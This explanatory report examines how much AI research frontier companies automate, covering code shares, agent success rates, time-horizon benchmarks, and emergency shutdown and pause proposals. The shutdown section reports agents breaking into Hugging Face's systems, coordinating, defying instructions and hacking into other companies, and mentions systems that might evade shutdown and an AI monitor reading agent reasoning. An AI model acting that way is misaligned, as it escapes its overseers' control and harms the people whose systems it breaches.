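# How Much AI Research Is Done by AI, and the Case for Emergency Shutdown

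## What does it mean for AI to automate AI research, and why is shutdown discussed with it?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop new ones, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run. It has gone furthest inside frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. According to the report, some observers see the early stages of a loop in which AI improves itself, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to modern programming languages or spreadsheets.

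Emergency shutdown is a prepared means of quickly stopping an AI system, or cutting off what it needs to act, during a harmful event. Journalists usually call it a kill switch. It has uses outside research, and a bank might want one for an AI system that moves money. It is discussed with research automation because of two concerns that the workshop's participants affirmed. First, as AI systems do more of the research, people are likely to oversee less of it, and researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's systems produce. Second, if automation speeds up progress, everyone from researchers to lawmakers has less time to notice a problem and step in. These concerns are a reason to want a fast way to stop AI systems, though a reader can accept the evidence on automation without sharing them.

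### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or more adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. Engineers first have the network predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and a program adjusts the weights after each guess to improve later ones. In post-training, engineers then give the network instructions to follow and problems to solve, and the program reinforces whatever led to good answers. Engineers don't program the model's abilities directly, so they have to test it to find out what it can do.

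All of this uses compute, the computing power that companies get from specialised chips in large data centres. Training models, running them for customers and doing experiments all take a good deal of it. Researchers test ideas on small models before their company commits a large part of its chips to one big training run. They don't have enough chips to test every idea, so it matters which experiments they choose.

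An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a computer cluster. When asked why a program crashes, a chatbot gives an explanation, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs it, reads the new error message and tries again, for minutes or hours.

### What the work consists of

Forecasters have mostly estimated how close AI is to doing AI research by extending trends that are easy to measure, such as the growth of compute or the length of the tasks that models can complete. Neither trend shows which parts of the job AI can do. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, proposes a list of the tasks that make up AI research. The idea comes from O\*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET itself is far too coarse for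 this purpose. One of its entries for computer researchers is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

Epoch AI's list groups more than sixty tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Suppose a company's model tends to lose track of the beginning of a long document.

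- **Decide:** a team chooses to work on this problem this month and to leave the model's arithmetic mistakes for later.
- **Design:** the team plans a comparison between two small models, identical except that one sees many more long documents in training, and settles how to score them.
- **Build:** engineers write the training code and collect the documents.
- **Run:** they start the training, watch it overnight and restart it when a machine fails.
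- **Analyse:** the new model does better on long documents and slightly worse on short questions, and someone has to find out whether the loss is real or an accident of the test.
- **Communicate:** the team writes two pages for the people who decide what goes into the next large model.

Each category divides into tasks. "Run", for example, covers watching training and test runs, keeping the chip clusters healthy, and keeping the service that customers use stable. Epoch AI's researchers split a task if they thought AI would take over two parts of it at very different times. They then rated every task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement).

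The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, which they call quite subjective. A more serious limitation is that the list describes how people do research. Future AI systems might make progress in a completely different way, and some tasks may disappear. For example, agents that share information in other ways may not need the two-page memo. The list is still useful as a description of today's work, because it helps readers avoid the common mistake of assuming that progress in one category means progress in all six.

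Some categories are also easier to automate than others. Toner and colleagues describe two main roles at frontier companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate compute. Research engineers write code, fix bugs, monitor experiments and gather data. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), researchers expected AI to take over engineering more easily than generating ideas. Anthropic described a similar divide in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an account of its own work. It reported that its model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

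### From suggesting code to full automation

It helps to separate four stages, which differ in how much a person still has to supply.

When AI suggests code, an engineer does nearly all the work. They ask a chatbot for a few lines and copy them into an editor. Anthropic says its staff worked this way from 2023 to 2025.

When AI carries out set tasks, a person says what to do and an agent does it. Anthropic compares the growth in what Claude can handle to how an employee's work changes with experience. Its example of a beginner's task is "The export button isn't working, please fix it." The person has already identified the problem, and anyone can check the result by pressing the button.

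An agent that runs a project under human direction has to do more, because the person gives it a goal and it has to find the method. For example, an employee with some experience might be asked to find out why a network slows down under heavy load. In April 2026, Anthropic published a research project of this kind, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the rules for scoring the results. Agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

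AI research would be fully automated when AI systems could develop a successor with no human contribution. They would then also have to answer "What should the team build next quarter?", a question Anthropic gives as typical of its most senior staff. In June 2026 the company wrote of full automation, "We are not there yet", and added that it was not inevitable.

These stages fit Epoch AI's scale fairly well. Suggesting code is a 2, where AI assists and a person drives. Doing set tasks is a 3, where AI does large chunks under close direction. Carrying out directed projects is a 4, where AI does most of the work from a high-level request. Full automation would require a 5 on every task that still needed doing. One company can be at several stages at once, with agents building and running experiments while people decide which ones get chips. So although Anthropic put the share of code written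 by AI at more than 80% in May 2026, this does not mean that AI does that share of the research. Toner and colleagues decline to draw a sharp line between AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them, since real work mixes the two.

### Recursive self-improvement

Full automation matters to forecasters mainly because it might lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each AI system builds a better one. Anthropic uses the term for only the first step, a system's ability to design and develop its own successor.

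The idea of AI automating AI research predates the technology. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper based on talks from 1962 and 1963. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often leave out this condition, which linked self-improvement to control from the start.

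Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build this machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. His argument is also weak in one respect. Even if a machine could design a better one, the improvement might be small or slow, and if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the loop may slow down instead of exploding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of machine intelligence, acknowledges that many people have questioned Good's confidence.

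The present discussion also starts from a less capable machine than Good's, which had to beat everyone at everything. A system that was good at AI research and mediocre at the rest could still start the loop. Toner and colleagues describe how acceleration might begin well before full automation, as AI takes over a steadily larger fraction of the work. Companies now discuss the possibility openly. OpenAI published its concerns about recursive self-improvement in December 2025, six months before Anthropic did, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

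### Shutdown, pause and pacing

Three different proposals for stopping or slowing AI go by overlapping names.

Emergency shutdown is a response to a harmful event that is under way or seems about to start. OpenAI overhauled its shutdown procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which host a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor reads the reasoning agents write as they work and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

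A pause is a planned, temporary halt to some kind of AI development, and it doesn't have to be triggered by a harmful event. The American public radio station KLCC (2026) reported that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders planned to introduce a bill that would pause AI development and create a regulator for the industry. Every model already in use could keep running during a pause on development.

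That same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, without necessarily stopping. For example, a rule could make companies wait some weeks before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The News International's *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026) reports that Amodei was open to regulation by the right coalition of elected governments, but worried that a single government could abuse the technology.

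A company can shut down its own agents without anyone else's cooperation. It can also pause development alone, but Anthropic argues that this "accomplishes much less", because it mostly changes which company is in front. A more effective pause would require several well-funded developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called this a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026), in which everyone might prefer that all developers slow down but nobody wants to be the only one to do so.

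Public debate blurs the difference between urging a pause and asking for the option to pause. When Anthropic published its June account, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. Anthropic had asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause", and said it expected to use that option if other developers near the frontier verifiably slowed or paused too. Scientific American was more accurate in its summary that the companies should be ready to slow down.

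### Clark's brake and Clark's kill switch

Clark did more than anyone to link the two subjects publicly, in two sets of remarks three months apart. The first came in June 2026, the same week as Anthropic's account, which Clark co-wrote. "Right now, it's like the AI industry has a gas pedal," Clark told the BBC's *Newsnight*, in a report that MyJoyOnline republished, "but it doesn't have a brake pedal." Quartz (2026) reported that Clark told CNN "surely at some point in the future we might want that option".

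The brake in these remarks is a way to slow or pause AI development, not to switch off a system that has started to do harm. Clark did not say that it was time to use the brake or explain how anyone might build it. Clark drew a comparison with the early oil industry, which society eventually brought under sensible regulation. At the time, no large AI company, including Anthropic, had said it would pause its own research.

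In a BBC interview published on 14 September, Clark said that over the summer agents had coordinated with each other, sometimes acted against their instructions, and in some cases hacked out of one company and into others. The interviewer, Faisal Islam, asked whether Anthropic could pull the plug on its systems. Clark answered that most AI companies had ways to do that and that Anthropic had systems in place. "Should you mandate that companies definitely have a kill switch," Clark then asked, as quoted in *AI kill switches may need to be mandatory* (Constantin, 2026), "and is that kill switch verifiable by a third party?" Clark added that society "might want to eventually pass rules around" this.

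Clark's remark about emergency shutdown was more tentative than some of the coverage. Sky TG24's *Ia, cofondatore Anthropic* (2026) reported Clark as stating that a shutdown switch open to outside checking might have to become compulsory. In Constantin's version, Clark raised this as a question and said it belonged in the wider policy debate. Clark's wording leaves open what the switch would disconnect, who would check it and who could order its use. Even if a company has ways to shut a system down, they might not work if the system tried to evade them. Clark argued for acting early, while only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, but did not share the estimate of Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, that AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction, and said such figures were not that useful.

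## How much of the work inside AI companies do AI systems do?

The answer depends heavily on which work is counted. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80% of the code, but the company estimates that Claude leads only about a quarter of AI research and development. At OpenAI, agents run for several hours for every hour a researcher works, but they do very little high-level planning.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed figures about their own staff, but these don't show what share of the work at Meta, xAI or the Chinese companies is automated. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the systems they are measuring, so they have a commercial reason to make the systems' work look impressive, though each has published some unflattering results.

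### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic attributed to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code it merged in May 2026. Merging code means adding it to the shared collection that a company's products and experiments run on. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code, its coding agent.

Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more. Both numbers can be right, because the higher one includes scripts and experimental code, much of it written for a single use, while the 80% figure covers only merged code. The 80% figure probably understates Claude's share, because Anthropic's tracking system misses some of Claude's lines. People typed less than a fifth of the merged code, since the rest includes those missed lines and files that ordinary programs generated automatically.

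The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when agents started working alone for longer.

Together, the two figures show that most of Claude's code adds to the engineers' earlier output rather than replacing it. For every 100 lines that a typical engineer merged in 2024, they merged about 800 in the spring of 2026. If Claude wrote roughly four-fifths of those, or 640 lines, at least 540 of its lines were code that nobody would have merged at the 2024 rate.

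Some of this additional code is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic lists this among the jobs its staff would otherwise never have done, so the fixes count towards Claude's share of the code but replaced no human work. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure because a company takes on different work once it has AI systems.

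Other additional code may be worth very little. In October 2025, a writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. That guess is more than a year old, and agents have improved a lot since, but Anthropic agrees with the general point. It calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

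### Is the code any good?

Good code has to work, and other engineers have to be able to understand and build on it. Anthropic relies on its employees' opinions to judge readability, and they don't fully agree. Many thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

Anthropic checks whether the code works by looking at sessions in which employees use Claude Code. A second copy of Claude reads each session and judges whether the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer doesn't know in advance what an answer would look like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In one such session, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else.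 Claude changed one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

The crash is a convincing example because anyone could see that the jobs had stopped failing, but many sessions have no such check. A judge that reads only the session can't account for a bug that turns up a month later, and users won't correct mistakes they don't notice. When one copy of Claude grades another, it may also miss the same kinds of mistakes.

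Older evidence shows how widely automatic checks and human reviewers can disagree. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real problems from software projects. The agent's solutions passed the project maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read a sample of the solutions and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Today's agents are far better, so the numbers no longer apply, but the finding is still a good reason to ask who or what judged a task successful.

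Claude now reviews every proposed code change at Anthropic before engineers can merge it. The company examined past failures of its claude.ai website and estimated that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them and missed the other two-thirds. Anthropic presents this as a strong result because some of the world's best engineers had missed the bugs that Claude would have caught.

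### How 80% of the code can be a fifth of the work

This example returns to the team whose model loses track of the beginning of long documents. The numbers below are invented, but the division of labour is realistic. The days show how long the work would take a skilled person without AI.

| Work | Days | Lines merged | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem and design the comparison | 5 | 0 | People |
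| Write tests, charts and a program that collects documents | 2 | 800 | Agent |
| Change how the training program handles long documents | 5 | 200 | Engineer |
| Watch the training runs | 2 | 0 | Agent |
| Find out why scores on short questions fell | 6 | 0 | People |

The agent writes 800 of the 1,000 lines (80%), but it does four of the twenty days' work (20%) and none of the three hardest jobs. The engineer's 200 lines take longer than the agent's 800 because a small mistake in them could spoil the whole experiment.

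Suppose that next time the engineer also has the agent write the change to the training program. AI now writes 100% of the code, but it still does only nine of the twenty days' work. Once AI writes nearly all of a company's code, the code share can't rise much further, whatever happens to the rest of the research. The code share also leaves out work that agents do without writing code, such as the two days the agent in this example spends watching training runs.

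A better measure would weight each task by the time it takes people. Anthropic published one in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from under 1% in February (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises, which is roughly a 4 on Epoch AI's five-point scale. In Anthropic's example, Claude finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to put it into use.

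This is probably the most informative single number that either company has released, and it is far below 80%. But Claude supplied some of the ratings behind it. The measure also counts a task in full once Claude does most of it, and not at all before then, so a modest improvement could push many tasks over the threshold at once. The jump from 1% to 26% in six months may therefore exaggerate how much changed. Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, though it doesn't lead that work.

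Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor this measure and others. Until then, readers mostly have to trust the company's own ratings.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI has published more about how its staff use agents than about who writes its code. Its figures come from *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and a sequel published under the same main title on 18 November. The company uses "researcher" to mean anyone in its research organisation, including managers and the people who build infrastructure.

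In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. The Rundown AI reports a later average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that 3.1 agent-workdays may sound like three additional researchers.

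Agent-workdays and human workdays aren't equivalent. As the investor Tunguz notes about these figures, people go home after eight hours and agents don't. One agent running day and night adds up to three agent-workdays, so the August number is about what OpenAI would get if each researcher had a single agent running around the clock. Running time also includes wasted time, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends the night solving the problem.

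In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. By that measure, six people with agents are about as good as ten without them, so agents add about two-thirds of a person per researcher. Counting each agent workday as a person's gives 5.7 people per researcher. The survey question was hypothetical and the conversion is crude, but the difference is too large to ignore.

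OpenAI also reports what its agents' work would cost at the list prices outside customers pay. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 a day, up from $14 in late March by Tunguz's reading of the data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives $2,400 for October. Use is very uneven. Researchers at the 90th percentile used over $7,000 a day in August and $23,000 in October. Fortune (2026) reported that a few people seemed comfortable running many agents, while most used them more sparingly and hesitantly.

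In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, Emberson estimated how fast this spending was growing. Emberson fitted growth lines to the data and let the growth rate change at certain dates, so the monthly doubling describes only the recent part of the year. OpenAI's later numbers fit the estimate fairly well, since going from $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October takes two doublings in about two months. But median use rose by only 62% from September to October, which would mean doubling about every six weeks.

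The dollar figure doubling every month does not mean that research output does too. If a researcher sends the same requests to a model that costs twice as much, the figure doubles even though the agent does no more work. OpenAI lists the move to more expensive models as one possible cause of the increase, along with changes in the models' behavior and in the software around them.

The amount of text that agents produce, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), has similar problems. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many over the same period, but presumably didn't complete 13 times as much legal work.

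### How often agents succeed without help

Success rates better indicate whether agents finish the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI groups tasks by its estimate of how long they would take a person, then uses an AI system to judge the outcome of each.

EconoTimes reports that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in March 2026 and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Despite these large gains, agents in October still failed or needed help on more than half of the shorter tasks and about two-thirds of the longer ones.

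OpenAI warns that the increase doesn't come only from better agents, because researchers choose what to delegate and their choices may have changed. This could bias the figures in either direction. Researchers may have learned which tasks agents do well and stopped assigning the others, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. Or they may have started trusting agents with messier problems, in which case the real improvement is larger than it looks. Either way, the tasks aren't a random sample of research. Researchers will never assign a job they think only they can do, so it can't count as a failure.

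OpenAI's September figures also left out tasks whose outcome its AI grader couldn't determine. Unclear outcomes seem more likely for difficult, open-ended work than for a program that either runs or crashes. If so, the reported success rates overstate how often agents succeeded across all the tasks they attempted.

The averages conceal big differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing serving code, the software that runs a finished model quickly and reliably for users. That is a coding job, and coding is supposed to be what agents do best, so it would be a mistake to treat coding as one task that AI has or hasn't automated. The result also depends on what is measured. If an agent writes nearly every line of a program while an engineer repeatedly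 corrects its course, the work would look almost fully automated in a count of lines but would fail OpenAI's test of unaided success.

In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the six months before the announcement, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, which allows for human direction, but the word "automated" suggests more independence than the agents had.

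### Which parts people still do

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories of research work. In January 2026, most of that output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were producing more in every category, notably technical help and monitoring runs.

Daily life at OpenAI also provides evidence that AI is giving more technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, as did requests in one of the main internal technical support channels. Fortune reported that several teams had stopped the sessions, but OpenAI mentions only one that had stopped entirely. An Anthropic employee described the same change with some regret, saying that colleagues used to ask each other for help getting a script to run and that each request that now goes to Claude is "a lost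 bid for human collaboration".

High-level planning, which belongs under "decide", remained a minimal share of the agents' output. But tokens are a poor measure of planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence and the project's code may take thousands of lines. Planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. The companies' descriptions of their work are better evidence. OpenAI says that people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing goals, judging which results to trust, and deciding when to give up on an approach. METR, an outside evaluator, examined Anthropic's work between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, it concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions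 to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

People therefore do a larger share of "decide" than of the other five categories, and they still do the parts of "design" and "analyse" that call for judgement. "Build" and "run" are the most automated, though "build" is still uneven, with a 25% success rate for serving code.

People also have more checking to do. When agents finish only about half of their tasks unaided, someone has to check which tasks succeeded. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown, and it expects engineers to eventually stop writing code and only review it. A company can relieve the bottleneck by having AI review code, as Anthropic partly does, but its staff then know less about what they are merging. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea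 what I’ve been up to anymore."

Humans may not keep their advantage in research ideas for long. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sample of ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's flagship models. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

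## What can AI systems do alone in tests of research ability?

AI agents now outperform skilled people at improving a program or a method when a computer can score every attempt. They do much worse when they have to work out for themselves what a good answer looks like.

Company records don't separate these two abilities well, because employees choose the tasks and help agents that get stuck. In a test, every system gets the same task, and in the better tests people attempt it too.

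### The first research benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a standard way of scoring the answers. In RE-Bench, agents and human experts worked under time limits on the same seven problems in machine-learning engineering. MLE-bench consisted of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. In CORE-Bench, agents received the code and data behind published studies and had to reproduce the results. PaperBench, from OpenAI, was harder because agents had to write the code themselves.

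These benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic reports that AI systems completed about 20% of CORE-Bench in 2024 and nearly all of it fifteen months later. RE-Bench became part of a larger set of tasks that METR uses to estimate time horizons. In all four benchmarks, the organisers decided in advance what counted as success, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could decide that itself.

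### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a human. METR describes its current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The organisation first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program checks the results. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. One way to write this curve is:

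p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of success on an eight-hour task, 33% on a sixteen-hour task and 80% on a two-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore two hours, a quarter of its 50% time horizon.

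An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

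The human times come from people who are new to the project, like freelancers or recent hires. An employee who knows the code well would often be faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a day of that employee's work. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

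Time horizons have grown very quickly all the same:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. METR updated its results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, citing the technology publication The Information, which is also the source of the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

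### Why the strongest models are hard to measure

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that models failed. Understanding AI, a newsletter, noted that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. METR (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated in a February progress report, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

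Adding longer tasks helps, but then someone has to find out how long they take people. In the January version, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times could matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the true value of a reported 40-hour horizon could be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92.

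The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) left out publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, because the model had scored very highly on the public RE-Bench tasks. The trend is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one model.

A steady doubling time for AI time horizons doesn't mean that models improved by equal amounts with each doubling. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

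Researchers also cannot use these tasks to show that a model is almost always reliable. METR (2026) calculates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. This is a serious gap for research automation because a mistake that occurs once in fifty attempts could ruin an expensive training run.

The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The work-week horizon is therefore weak evidence of how well a model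 would do a week of work that depends on judgement.

### When there is a score to improve

Anthropic repeats one experiment each time it releases a model. It gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the original program 4 times faster.

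These numbers don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. The possible gain depends on how inefficient the original program is, and engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code used to train frontier models. Anthropic advises against relying on the absolute figure. The comparison between models is more useful, since each started from the same code. The human figure is less informative than it looks because it doesn't show how far a person would get in a week.

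Speeding up a program is a narrow task. Agents had much more freedom in Anthropic's April 2026 project on supervising stronger models. They had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured progress between a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance when it learned from correct answers:

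share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a week, so the amounts of effort were unequal. But the compute cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. A company could easily afford to run such a search again, whereas it would struggle to find twenty spare researchers for a week.

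A more important limitation is that the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents were free to choose how they worked, but their goal was still to raise a score. A method can do that by exploiting something particular to the small experiment, and you can't tell this from the score alone. Someone has to ask whether the result will hold elsewhere and then test it.

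### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Automatic scores can also mislead in ordinary programming, as METR's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed. The problem is smaller with newer agents, but it remains. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems.

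Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, created FrontierCode to measure whether code is good enough to merge. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the original tasks and spent over 40 hours on each, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that an agent's solution has to pass tests the agent can't see and meet the maintainer's written criteria, such as leaving other features intact and following the project's style.

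Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. It is a better guide than SWE-bench to whether a research team could use an agent's code without rewriting it, though written criteria can only approximate what a maintainer would decide, and Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported a score of 49.1%, the best in its comparison but still far from full marks.

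### Choosing the next step

Researchers often have to decide what to try next without knowing which option will work, whereas maintainers can at least write down what they want from a piece of code. Anthropic tested the ability to make these decisions using real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers and Claude had investigated problems such as a training run that kept crashing.

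The company picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that delayed the solution. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. This judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better in 51% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

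The 64% comes from moments that Anthropic chose because its staff had made a poor decision, and almost any sensible alternative might beat a decision that turned out badly. The figure therefore doesn't show that Claude now has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. When the company also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

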